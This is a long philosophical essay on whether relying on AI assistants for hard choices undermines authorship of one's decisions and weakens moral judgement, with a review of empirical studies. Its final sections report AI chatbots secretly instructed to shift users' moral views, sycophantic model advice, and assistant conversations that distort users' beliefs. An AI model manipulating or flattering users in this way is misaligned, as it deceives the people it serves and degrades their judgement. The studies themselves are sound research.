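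Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, try to show what machines lack by looking at how they break ties. Suppose several neural networks have a tied vote on whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat. The system might favour whichever animal appeared more often in its training data, or compare how confident the networks were. If neither method works, it can apply an arbitrary rule or generate a random number. A human manager with two equally good candidates, by contrast, might make one candidate's membership of a debating club her reason for hiring him.

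This is a poor test of Chang's view. The candidates are equally good, and she thinks people may pick at random between equally good options. We also can't infer much from photo-sorting software about an assistant that can argue for either candidate.

The authorship argument would hold even if machines had a will. An AI that could commit to philosophy would create a reason only for itself, because a will-based reason is a reason only for whoever creates it. The graduate's best friend has a will, but he can't commit to philosophy for her either. Wang thinks AI agents could resolve hard choices, rather than pick arbitrarily, only if they could modify their own objectives. Even an agent that did so would leave the graduate's commitments unchanged.

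### Can people commit through a machine?

Laitinen and Sahlgren also ask whether people could supply the missing commitment. A robot's designers might program it to always choose one option over another that is on a par with it. The robot would no longer treat that choice as hard, but it would face a new hard choice as soon as someone slightly improved the rejected option.

They also doubt that the designers are entitled to commit for anyone. Only the chairperson can run a meeting, and nobody can make the meeting's decisions in advance. Someone who builds a faulty voting machine has power over the result but does not cast the citizens' votes. Similarly, a company that makes its assistant favour safe careers may greatly influence the graduate's life, but it has not made safety *her* reason for anything.

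Users seem better placed because they could enter their values as settings. Laitinen and Sahlgren reply that those values will conflict in ways the user didn't foresee, and that a robot acting independently makes its own choices, not the user's. The user could settle a particular hard choice only if the robot stopped and phoned her.

This is too strict about instructions given in advance. If the graduate has committed to intellectual excitement and tells an AI agent to apply to the most exciting philosophy departments, the agent is carrying out her commitment, much as a lawyer carries out a client's wishes. But two departments may be exciting in such different ways that they are on a par. Her instruction doesn't cover that case, so the agent has to ask her or pick one itself.

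Finally, Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest that a robot might treat all the options in a hard choice as good enough, choose one and move on. That seems sensible for a delivery robot with two routes to the same house, because its owner is unlikely to care which route she commits to. If a robot chose the graduate's career this way, the graduate would be in the same position as a drifter, with a career they hadn't committed to.

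### Villiger on assistance

Villiger agrees that parity is a problem for AI that decides in our place, but not for AI that assists us. His reply follows Chang's distinction between drifting and committing.

A drifter needs little help, since she can take any one of the options. But some people can't bring themselves to choose, or don't want to, and Villiger says AI can then serve as a coin toss. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang says that flipping a coin in a hard choice is never "intrinsically permissible", meaning that how the options compare never makes it acceptable. Other grounds, such as saving time, still could. A graduate who has already lost a month to worrying might have such a ground for asking an AI to choose.

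Unlike a coin, though, an assistant that picks law will probably explain its choice with a paragraph about financial security, and the drifter may come away believing that law is better. Different people's coin flips are also independent, but if one widely used assistant leans towards safe careers, it will push a great many drifters the same way. Villiger avoids the problem of bias by assuming that his AI has none.

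He thinks AI can help in two ways when someone wants to commit. Talking through the options may prompt her to reflect, and she may then come up with a new will-based reason whose content is entirely her own. Or she may adopt a consideration from the AI's text that was not already among her given reasons, in which case the content comes at least partly from the AI.

His example is a choice between becoming a physician and becoming a philosopher. After talking with an AI, you might realise you want to be the kind of person who takes responsibility for others' well-being, and so commit to medicine. Or you might read its description of someone who pursues truth regardless of practical use, adopt that aspiration, and commit to philosophy.

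Villiger considers the objection that you have then passed the authorship of your decision to the machine. He grants that this would be true if you asked ChatGPT what to do and committed to whatever it said. Such a commitment would not rest on any reason, he says, because language models do not think and so produce only text. But if you recognise a reason in the text and adopt it, it becomes your own. He compares this with an argument by Porsdam Mann and colleagues about medical decisions. They argue that it should not matter whether a language model or a doctor first suggested a reason, so long as people evaluate it and reach their own conclusion.

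He is right that the origin of a consideration doesn't matter. People get ideas about how to live from novels, and nobody thinks the novelist has made the commitment for them. On Chang's account, the assistant doesn't need to suggest anything new. The graduate can commit to a feature already on her yellow pad, and the assistant might help by drawing her attention back to it.

Villiger's explanation of what is wrong with mere obedience is less convincing. If a chatbot correctly says that law pays well, the pay is a reason to go into law whether or not the chatbot thinks. And if the graduate did exactly what a wise friend told her, she would be no more committed than if she had obeyed ChatGPT, even though the friend thinks, because her own will is missing in both cases.

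It is also hard to say what adopting a reason involves beyond going along with it. The medical comparison doesn't help much, because a patient can evaluate a suggested reason by asking whether a treatment's benefits outweigh its side effects. In a hard choice, the graduate has already finished weighing, and Chang says that no reason guides her in committing to one feature rather than another. So the graduate cannot make the AI's suggestion her own by showing it is the best one.

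She could ask herself whether the pursuit of truth still strikes her as a reason a month after the conversation, and whether she would have adopted the opposite reason if the assistant had argued for it just as fluently. If she would have, the assistant determined what she chose. But on Chang's definition she has still committed, as has a son whose parents raised him to put his whole will behind medicine. Villiger has shown that a person can use AI and remain the author of her choice, but not that she remains its author whenever she adopts what the AI suggests.

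### Could you commit to following your adviser?

Suppose the graduate sincerely resolves to do whatever her assistant recommends. Villiger would say that this commitment rests on no reasons. But people do commit themselves to following others. It would be presumptuous to use the word "drifter" for a novice who vows obedience and goes where her abbess sends her, or for a man who asks his family to find him a wife and stands behind the marriage for fifty years.

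Chang's account seems to allow for such people. On her account, a person commits to an option by willing one of its features to be a reason for choosing it, and being recommended by a teacher is a feature of a career. If a woman is choosing between two careers that are otherwise on a par, and she wills her teacher's recommendation to be a reason, she may then have most reason to take the career her teacher recommends. Her teacher has picked the career, but her own will is behind the choice. It is not obvious why an AI assistant couldn't do the same for her.

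Arranged marriages are often a different case. Many people who accept one commit to the person their family introduced, as someone might commit to George after a casual fling. They aren't committing to the family's judgement, so their marriages show only that people can commit to what others have selected for them.

The vow of obedience is closer to the graduate's resolution, but the novice usually stands behind much more than the abbess's orders. She believes in a way of life that includes humility and prayer, and she could recognise an order that betrayed it. The abbess fills in the details of a life the novice has already put herself behind. A person might use an assistant in a similar way if she had told it what she stood for and could tell when its advice went against that.

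Someone who commits only to doing what the assistant says has nothing of this kind to check its advice against. It might recommend law this year and philosophy after the next software update, and she would have a will-based reason to follow it each time. The only decision she would make herself is to obey the assistant, and its recommendations would determine what she did with her life.

She also lacks the usual reason for following an adviser, that the adviser knows better, because when two careers are on a par, neither is better. She would need another reason, most likely relief at not having to decide. Chang can't easily rule this out. Chang allows people to commit to the ease of short hair, and the ease of being told what to do seems no less intelligible.

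So on Chang's account, a person probably can commit to following a machine. Someone who does puts her will behind a feature of whatever the machine selects, so line 4 of the authorship argument is false in her case. If her life still lacks something, the son whose parents raised him to want medicine lacked the same thing, and Chang's account of commitment doesn't identify it.

Even she cannot hand over everything. Suppose the assistant tells her to take a job in another city while her father is ill. Her commitment to following it gives her a reason to go, and her father gives her a reason to stay. *Hard Choices* says that given and will-based reasons can together leave options on a par, and that a person can then commit again. She can't settle this by asking the assistant, because the question is whether to go on obeying it. She has to judge for herself whether she can still stand behind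 its advice, and after years of following it she may have had little practice at making such judgments.

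## Why would delegating choices weaken moral judgement?

Someone who has resolved to follow her AI assistant must still judge, every so often, whether she can stand behind its advice. According to the practice argument, she gets worse at this the longer she follows it. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Judging what matters in a situation is a skill.
2. People gain and keep this skill only by practising it.
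3. They practise it mainly by making their own choices.
4. When they delegate choices to an AI, they make fewer of their own.
5. Nothing else makes up for the lost practice.
6. So people who delegate enough of their choices become worse at judging what matters.

Unlike the authorship argument, this one includes a prediction that people who delegate their choices for years will judge less well than they did before.

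### From custom to automation

John Stuart Mill made this argument against living by custom in *On Liberty* (1859). He says that people who do something because it is the custom make no choice, and so get no practice in telling what is best or in wanting it. Our mental and moral powers, "like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used". Mill admits that custom might keep such people on a good path and out of harm's way, but he asks what they would then be worth as human beings. He also imagines machines in human form that build houses, fight battles and say prayers, and thinks we would lose a great deal by replacing people with them.

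Mill was complaining about people who already let their neighbours choose for them. If the graduate would otherwise have copied her friends, she loses no practice by copying an assistant. AI weakens judgement only if it takes over choices that people would have made for themselves. There may be many of these, because custom leaves a lot open. A woman may know from custom that she should be grateful to her parents, but she still has to work out what to write to them after a quarrel, unless she asks an assistant.

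Shannon Vallor gave the worry its modern form by extending the idea of "deskilling" to the moral skills of soldiers. Sociologists use the term for what happened to machinists and other workers whose abilities lost value when factories adopted automated tools. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) argues that soldiers learn restraint and compassion in the use of force through repeated practice, and that autonomous weapons could deprive them of that practice. She thinks the danger remains even if a human supervises the machine and can step in. She doesn't think every technology deskills people. Computers freed many office workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work, and she says that whether a particular technology has this effect is an empirical question.

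On Vallor's account, honest people want to tell the truth, but they have also learned whom to tell, when, and how much. This skill isn't enough for the virtue of honesty, since someone might use it only when it suits her, but without it even a person who sincerely wants to be honest will often get it wrong. So if an assistant weakened people's moral skill, even those who cared as much as ever about doing right would do it less well.

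Vallor later applied the argument to new media and social robots. She added that technology could also improve people's moral skills, but thought market and cultural forces were not pushing it that way. Vallor (2017) says in *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* that the "only acceptable use" of AI is to support our own moral and intellectual growth. That is too strict, because an AI system that finds a tumour in a scan is worthwhile even if nobody becomes wiser.

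In his June 2026 Atlantic essay *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that a chatbot is a fictional character, much like a Julius Caesar whose lines a language model has written. He thinks people who mistake it for a moral agent will hold the wrong party responsible for what happens when someone uses it. The news aggregator PulseAugur quotes his warning that off-loading ethical decisions "will result in an atrophy of moral reasoning", which he considers worse than any atrophy from off-loading tasks like writing code. According to another PulseAugur summary, *Ted Chiang*, he also sees delegating decisions to a language model as an attempt to off-load accountability.

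Chiang's complaint that delegating lets people dodge responsibility is separate from his complaint that it weakens their judgement. A manager with excellent judgement can blame the software for a single dismissal, and her judgement will be no worse the next day. His claim that chatbots are not conscious doesn't support his claim that judgement weakens, since people would lose just as much practice by deferring to a conscious machine or a wise uncle.

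Institutions can have the same effect without any AI. Crooked Timber's *moral deskilling* (2025) uses the term for what managers have done to professional work since the 1980s, breaking virtue into small components that they can control, as factory owners once did with the baker's craft. In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd responds to Vallor by tracing ethical deskilling in armed forces more to institutional structures than to individual soldiers' traits. Unlike soldiers, who can't refuse the weapons they are given, the graduate using an assistant at home can close the app whenever she likes, so the practice argument has to explain why she would go on delegating.

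### Is judgement a skill that fades?

Stichter explains in *Virtue as a Skill* that philosophers have compared virtues with practical skills since ancient Greece, because both involve knowing how to act well in particular situations. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought moral judgement was easier than this comparison suggests, and that anyone who wants to know their duty can usually see it. If he was right, judging what matters would be more like walking than playing hockey, and people would be unlikely to lose the ability by delegating some of their choices.

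Shepherd, in *Practical structure and moral skill*, doesn't find Reid's view believable, because many of us regularly fail morally with our children and partners, or when we are tired, and struggle to see what is right in an unfamiliar situation. He thinks most adults have basic moral competence rather than moral skill, and compares them to a father who plays hockey at weekends rather than a professional player. He argues that nobody could become skilled at living as a whole, because life contains too many different kinds of situation, and that even a narrower moral skill is prone to go wrong.

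If Shepherd is right, we should expect smaller losses from lack of practice, because most people have no great skill to lose, though they can still get worse. The damage may also be limited to the kind of task they delegate. A man who lets an assistant write all his letters of condolence may become worse at consoling people, but he could still tell when a colleague was being treated unfairly.

The second premise combines two claims, that people need practice to gain the skill and that they need it to keep the skill. There is better evidence for the first. In *The Glass Cage*, the writer Nicholas Carr cites experiments in which people who did more of the mental work themselves remembered and understood more afterwards. The philosopher John Danaher describes one of these experiments in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*. People solved a puzzle about getting missionaries safely across a river,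 some with software that showed them which moves were allowed. They were quicker at first, but the people without this help went on to make fewer wrong moves and remembered the solution better eight months later.

These people were learning something new, and solving a river puzzle is very different from deciding what you owe a friend. Some abilities, such as riding a bicycle, also last for decades without practice. The practice argument is therefore more convincing for a nineteen-year-old who has always asked an assistant how to treat her friends than for her grandmother, who made these decisions herself for sixty years and only recently started asking.

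### Which choices supply the practice?

People exercise moral judgement when they argue about a novel, serve on a jury, or talk over a friend's divorce, so Mill can't be quite right that we exercise it only in making a choice. But they don't have to live with the result in these cases, and they may never find out if they were wrong about the novel.

It matters whether people find out how their choices turn out. Shepherd notes that researchers who study expertise emphasise deliberate practice, in which people work on a specific weakness, see how they did, and adjust. A career choice is very poor practice by this standard, because the graduate may make only two or three in her life, and if she chooses philosophy, she never sees how law would have gone.

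Everyday choices are much better practice. If she teases her flatmate and it hurts him, she sees it in his face and can do better the next day. She gives up one chance to practise if she delegates the choice between law and philosophy, but several a day if she lets an assistant answer her messages. The Claude users with the scripted courtships seem to have done the latter. The practice argument is therefore mostly about small choices, while the authorship argument matters most for important ones.

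Using an assistant doesn't always mean less practice, either. To get useful advice about her parents, the graduate must describe what they gave up for her and what she thinks they expect, and putting this into words may help her see the situation better. If she then disagrees with the advice and says why, she has probably practised more than if she had settled the matter by habit. So the fourth premise may be false of someone who uses the assistant to think a choice through, though it is true of someone who sends the assistant's reply unread.

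### How good advice can discourage judgement

The other Danaher paper, *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, argues that robots and AI will reduce people's ability and willingness to act as responsible moral agents. Chan (2020), in *The rise of artificial intelligence and the crisis of moral passivity*, replies that Danaher has to show that people will come to rely on AI enough for this to happen. The most plausible cause of such reliance would be a feedback loop that begins with good advice.

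Suppose the graduate first asks her assistant about rents and visa rules, and it is nearly always right. She then asks how to handle a difficult flatmate, and its advice works. The next time she and the flatmate quarrel, she asks sooner. She now exercises her judgement less and it stops improving, while the assistant's makers keep releasing better versions. Each time she compares its judgement with her own, she has more reason to defer to it, and deferring is likely to widen the gap a little.

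She does nothing foolish, and the assistant never manipulates her. Bad advice would slow the loop, because after a few disasters she would go back to using her own judgement.

A loss of confidence alone can also drive the loop. The graduate may judge as well as ever but trust her judgement less, because it is slow and hesitant while the assistant's answers are quick and fluent. She might regain the willingness to judge after a month without her phone, whereas lost ability would take longer to rebuild.

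If Chang is right about hard choices, the loop should stop when it reaches them. When law and philosophy are on a par, the assistant cannot know which is better, however well it has handled visas. But its career advice looks just like its visa advice, so the graduate may trust both equally.

People need their own judgement to recognise bad advice and stop following the adviser, and delegating choices weakens that judgement. Someone with no view of how to treat her flatmate cannot notice that the assistant's advice is unkind, and it seems good to her partly because she has nothing to compare it with.

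### What Chang adds

Chang comes closest to the practice argument in *how to think rationally*, where she says that we have to practise caring. She adds that people who accept the usual picture of choice, in which the world has already settled which option is right and we have to discover it, probably "won't even know" they have this capability. On her account, then, people may overlook the ability because of a false belief about choice. She doesn't say that it weakens when they leave their choices to a machine.

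In her TED talk, Chang criticises drifters for letting the world write the story of their lives, but she doesn't say that they lose the power to write it themselves. She told Cherwell that a child who follows all his parents' plans gives up some of his rational agency. But he may still have the ability he isn't using, just as people who let someone else drive can still know how to drive.

Even so, Chang's account adds a point that Mill and Vallor leave out. If some options are on a par, good judgement includes recognising when the weighing is finished and no option has won, and then committing to one of them. People get no practice in this from easy choices or from an assistant that ranks every pair of options. Each ranking also reinforces the belief that there was an answer to discover, so people who relied on the assistant might never find out that they can commit. Chang doesn't draw this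 conclusion in the interview, but it follows from what she says there. It also connects the practice argument with the distortion argument, since false rankings would hide the choices in which people could practise committing.

### Can the power to commit waste away?

The power to create reasons doesn't seem to weaken with disuse, and neither does the power to promise. James Griffin had promised nothing since he was twelve, but a new promise would still have bound him. If Chang is right, a woman who has drifted for twenty years can put her will behind something tomorrow and have a reason as real as anyone else's. Relying on a chatbot would not destroy this power, though serious brain damage might.

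Her ability to use the power well can fade. She can commit only to features of an option that she notices, and noticing takes attention. If she has long relied on an assistant to summarise her options, she may see only the features it lists, which could leave out the one she would most gladly have committed to. She also needs imagination, because she has to picture a life in philosophy before she can tell whether she could commit to it. And she may lose patience with open questions and reach for her phone when she might otherwise have committed.

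So "atrophy" is a reasonable word for the abilities around the power, though not for the power itself. These abilities are ordinary psychological capacities that researchers can test, and people who reject Chang's theory of reasons can worry about them just as much.

Commitment also trains attention. Chang says that after a child arrives, parents care less about buying another car and more about violin lessons. If they are committed to the child, they start to notice things they used to miss and get daily practice in judging what the child needs. A person who never commits to anything doesn't get this practice.

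### Danaher's defence of outsourcing

In his paper on AI assistants, Danaher takes the worry about lost ability seriously but concludes that there is no decisive objection to using them. He begins with the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote in 1911 that civilization advances as we learn to do more things without thinking about them. Whitehead compared thoughts to cavalry charges, which an army can make only a few times and should save for decisive moments. Carr replies that people who hand over their thinking don't save it for later, because their minds weaken.

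Danaher accepts that people probably get worse at tasks they hand over, but he denies that this is always bad. He was hopeless at tracking his money and found it boring. His bank now sorts his spending automatically and suggests how much to save, and he saves more each month than he used to. He no longer tries to keep a mental tally, and he doesn't miss it. He says Carr could make a general case against assistants only by showing that the decline spreads well beyond the task, or that it affects an ability so valuable that losing it would make life much worse.

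Moral judgement looks like such an ability. Danaher's verdict on assistants in general may not hold for moral choices, because he sets those aside in a footnote, having discussed them elsewhere, though he says that some of his points apply to them. His rule is that we should probably avoid an assistant's help if a task is valuable in itself, the decline in ability is likely to be widespread, and the practical benefits are slight. Working out how to treat people is plausibly valuable in itself, and a decline in it could affect almost every part of life. The benefits vary more, and someone who keeps ruining friendships may gain a great deal from an assistant that stops her sending angry messages.

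Danaher also points out that people do many things without thinking even when no machine is involved. If a man says "I love you" to his partner out of habit, it isn't obvious why that should be better than having an app say it for him. This complicates the practice argument, because practice turns deliberate acts into habits, and a kind person often helps without deliberating.

But someone acting from a practised habit can still respond to her situation. Shepherd says that skilled people's perception, emotions and attention can track reasons even when they don't put them into words. A kind person notices that her friend wants to be left alone today. A cheerful message she had scheduled on Monday would go out anyway. An assistant that read the friend's replies might adjust the message, but then the assistant would be getting better at noticing instead of her.

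### Is moral judgement like mental arithmetic?

Danaher cites the scientist David Krakauer, who compares calculators with the abacus. Skilled abacus users can still calculate well without one because they have learned to picture it, whereas relying on a calculator doesn't make people better at arithmetic without one. Krakauer thinks AI assistants are more like calculators. That depends on how people use them, since an assistant that asks the graduate what she owes her parents could leave her better able to answer on her own.

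Even if assistants are like calculators, losing our skill at arithmetic does little harm, for reasons that don't apply to moral judgement. We want a sum only for its answer, a second calculator can check the first, and we still know when to multiply and when to divide. A large part of moral judgement is asking the right question. Suppose the graduate asks how to stop her sister phoning so often, and the assistant suggests some polite ways. If the sister is phoning because she is in trouble, the graduate needed to notice that before she asked. An assistant might raise the possibility, but it has only the information she thought to give it.

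Danaher's reply that the result is what matters therefore works for technical skills but only for some moral tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill fairly or texting your partner that you have arrived safely. It works less well for a message of love. The technology critic Evan Selinger argues that such a message can be valuable because the sender is thinking of you at that moment. Vallor makes the broader point that we would find it sad if people could no longer make beautiful and useful things, even if machines supplied everything we needed, and she says this applies even more to moral skills.

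Danaher also argues that we rarely need to prepare for life without our devices, because we are hardly ever cut off from them. This usually holds for arithmetic, though Santa Clara University's *artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling* warns that societies become brittle when individuals do less for themselves, because a breakdown can leave many people facing situations they have not prepared for. The argument fails for moral judgement even if the network never goes down, because when a friend starts crying during dinner, you have to respond before you could type a question.

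Some skills that help people act well, such as remembering birthdays or dividing an inheritance equally, are like arithmetic. A man who needs his phone to remind him of birthdays can still judge what would please his daughter. Losing such skills does little harm, and people who find them difficult may treat others better with help.

### What happens to the time saved?

Whitehead's defence of automation assumes that people will use the effort they save for something more important. They can use it to practise moral judgement. Danaher cites research by Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir suggesting that people who are short of money or time have less attention and self-control left for anything else. If an assistant handles a single mother's benefit forms and appointments, she may have more patience with her children in the evening. She would then be practising moral judgement more than before,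 because she delegated paperwork and not her moral choices.

The reply is weaker when the choices she delegates are moral. People who leave all their small decisions about others to a machine may be out of practice when an important one comes. If the mother asks the assistant to settle every quarrel between her children, she saves effort but loses her best practice in being fair to them. She would have to practise fairness elsewhere, and most other places, such as her friendships and her job, also involve small choices that an assistant could make.

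*Outsourcing thinking* (2026) considers a related reply, that critics commit the "lump of cognition" fallacy by assuming there is a fixed amount of thinking to do. On this view, there is always more to think about, so people who hand one problem to an assistant can work on another. The essay accepts that people lose some skills by not using them, and asks which uses of AI are better or worse. That is also the right question to ask about moral judgement. There will always be more moral problems, but people may not take up new ones if an assistant can handle those too.

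## What does the evidence show about AI use and loss of judgement?

If the practice argument is right, people who leave enough of their choices to an AI will become worse at judging what matters. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Researchers have tested whether doctors and students do worse when they lose access to an AI, and whether people adopt an AI's moral opinions. Some of the results make the prediction more believable, but most are about something else.

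People often use "lost judgement" to describe four different effects. Suppose the graduate keeps asking her assistant how to treat her flatmate. She may follow its advice. She may feel less responsible for what happens because the assistant suggested it. After a year, she may be worse at handling a quarrel without the assistant than she used to be. If she has asked an assistant about such things since she was twelve, she may never have learned how to handle one.

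Only getting worse and never learning are losses of skill. People can follow advice because they have weighed it and found it good.

### Doctors who lose their AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, which is very different from moral judgement. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the share of examinations in which they find at least one is a standard measure of quality. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648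 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had about 28 years' experience on average. If they lost skill within months, long practice may protect people less than one would hope, and the grandmother who made her own decisions for sixty years may be less safe than she seemed.

But the study was observational, and the patients changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more people from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for every other difference. On days when the AI was running, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier.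 Yet a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials had estimated that such systems raise detection by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials overstated the benefit because using AI had already weakened the doctors' unaided work. It is also possible that the later patients had fewer adenomas.

Even if the decline is real, three months is a short time for doctors to lose the ability to recognise a growth. The researchers think the doctors may have become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI. Detection rates alone can't show whether they were making less effort or had become less able. According to Rogelberg (2025), Romańczyk told reporters that the result surprised him and that over-reliance on AI was probably part of the cause.

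Findings from colonoscopy research are also mixed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different study, by Okumura and colleagues, calls the findings reassuring.

### Fractions, reading and coursework

Randomised experiments give firmer evidence about cause, though on simpler tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) first gave 354 people 15 fraction problems online. Some had the chatbot GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, and then the researchers removed it without warning. On the last three, people who had had the AI solved 57% and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

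This comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weak participants with the AI could pass by asking it for the answers. In a second experiment, with 667 people, the researchers tested everyone before anyone could use the AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment tested reading comprehension.

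How people used the AI seems to have mattered a good deal. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group solved 65% of the last problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. Participants chose how to use it, so the more diligent ones may have been more likely to ask for hints. Still, this is what we would expect from the practice argument if thinking a problem through with an assistant counts as practice and copying its answer doesn't.

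People who copied answers may have missed the chance to warm up on easier problems, or no longer felt like making the effort. Their pay didn't depend on getting anything right. Both explanations are more likely than a quarter of an hour with a chatbot weakening what they had learned about fractions at school. Liu and colleagues warn against concluding that AI lowers ability and persistence in every kind of task.

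They cite two other experiments on people who are still learning. Bastani and colleagues found that high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, and that a version designed as a tutor did less harm. Barcaui found a lasting disadvantage among undergraduates who had used AI for coursework. These experiments are the clearest evidence that people may fail to acquire a skill in the first place.

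Whether the same would happen with moral skill depends partly on how much practice AI displaces. A student who lets a chatbot do her algebra may do no other algebra that week, but if she lets it write a difficult message to her father, she still has to get on with flatmates, teachers and strangers. An assistant would have to take over a large part of her social life before she lost as much practice in moral skill as she did in algebra.

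### Critical thinking at work

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people in office and professional jobs for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025) and collected 936 examples of how they used AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in themselves reported more. Many said their thinking had shifted from producing the work to checking it and fitting it together.

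This resembles part of the feedback loop in which the graduate trusts her assistant more and herself less. But Lee and colleagues surveyed people only once, so their results can't show that confidence in AI came first, or that anyone's thinking got worse over time. The survey also relied on people's reports of their own thinking. And less effort can be sensible. Someone who trusts an AI to tidy a spreadsheet has little to think about. Lee and colleagues point out that a worker who uses an AI's text unchanged may have read it critically and decided it was fine.

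Advice can also improve decisions. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States were given four scenarios, each built around a well-known bias, such as the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to carry on with something because of what we have already spent on it. Some participants had no AI, and others had AI advice in one of three forms. The advice reduced bias in some cases, depending on the bias and on the design of the adviser. This doesn't show how the same people would decide a month later without the advice. But unaided judgement is often poor, so a person who stops relying on it may be giving up less than she thinks.

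### Do people adopt an AI's moral opinions?

Experiments on moral advice are much closer to the subject, but they mostly measure whether people follow the advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes an experiment in which people judged whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT's advice shifted their answers whether or not it included an argument.

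In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), Venerina, Koch and colleagues adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people went along with a group that was plainly wrong. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas. On 12 of them, either six actors on a video call or a supposed AI gave an answer that most people in a control group had rejected. The AI was really a set of recordings in a robotic voice. It gave some participants only an answer, and gave others a sentence or two of ethical reasoning as well.

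People conformed much more when the AI gave reasons for its answers. On an index where a lower score means more conformity, people who heard the AI's reasons scored 1.23, while those who heard only its answers scored 1.56. The score for people who faced the group of human actors was 1.12, close to that of people who heard the AI's reasons. Venerina and colleagues had participants answer aloud straight after the AI or the actors, so some may have conformed without changing their minds.

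The two experiments' results conflict on whether reasons matter, and a third complicates the picture. Landes and colleagues varied the quality of the justification an AI gave for its moral advice, and found that people seldom adopted badly justified advice. This matters for the practice argument because someone who accepts good arguments and rejects bad ones is exercising judgement, even if she always agrees with the AI. Someone who is swayed as much by a bare answer as by one with reasons probably isn't, at least on that question.

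Opinions that people adopt from a chatbot can last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated an act above five, and for strictness if they had rated it below five.

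Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, the average rating of acts the chatbot had excused fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation, and was 6.8 at the follow-up. The average for acts it had condemned rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, though only 26 people had rated any act low enough to be included in that comparison. Ratings after the neutral conversations hardly changed.

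Besides the small sample, the method has the weakness that some of the change in ratings could have happened without the chatbot's influence. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate the same thing again, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. Ratings of the acts in the neutral conversations started near the middle, so they had less room to move. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but a chatbot that sometimes argued for *more* extreme ratings would have been a better test. They also infer that participants didn't notice the manipulation, since participants rated both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But someone may well notice that a chatbot is arguing for a conclusion and like it anyway.

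People can change their opinion without losing skill at judging. Someone who becomes more lenient after hearing a good argument may be judging better than before. To find out whether participants' skill had changed, the researchers would have had to give them new cases with no chatbot, but they asked them to rate the same cases again.

### Advice about people's own lives

People who respond to laboratory dilemmas don't have to live with their answers. In a more realistic trial, Luettgau and colleagues had people talk to GPT-4o about their health, careers or relationships. The share who said they had followed its advice depended little on what was at stake. More than 60% of people said they had followed advice that the researchers' automated ratings put in the high-stakes categories. Among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

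Luettgau and colleagues worry that people don adjust their reliance on AI to the possible consequences. That may be right, but people with serious problems also have more reason to act, and the advice was rarely harmful, so even a cautious person could have followed it. The trial also involved only one conversation, which is too little to weaken anyone's judgement.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, including how to set boundaries and repair a strained friendship. Some of the chatbots remembered earlier conversations or had information from a survey, and others knew nothing about the user. Repeated use affected how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than personalisation did. Asking an AI for advice could also change how willing people said they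 were to ask other people.

Every participant talked to a chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the AI and how much from spending five days thinking about relationships. But the result about human advice deserves further study. If people who consult an AI talk to their friends less, they get less practice in judging and hear less from the people most likely to tell them they are behaving badly.

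Akbulut and colleagues report work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that language models gave more sycophantic advice than people did, flattering and agreeing with the user more. In a later experiment, such advice made people in a conflict less inclined to act for the other person's benefit. This is perhaps the most direct evidence that AI advice can make people treat others worse. But it shows the effect of bad advice, whereas the practice argument says that people would lose something even if the advice were good.

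The largest body of evidence from ordinary use comes from Sharma and colleagues, who studied 1.5 million Claude conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users asked "am I wrong" or whether a partner was manipulating them, and Claude sometimes judged the partner's character in reply. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with this potential for distortion.

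The researchers then looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. They found signs of regretted or misguided actions in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. They found no case in which a user had come to make value judgements that weren't really her own, but they acknowledge that their method could detect such a case only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. This finding is therefore not very reassuring, because a person who had lost the ability to judge for herself would be among the least likely to complain about it.

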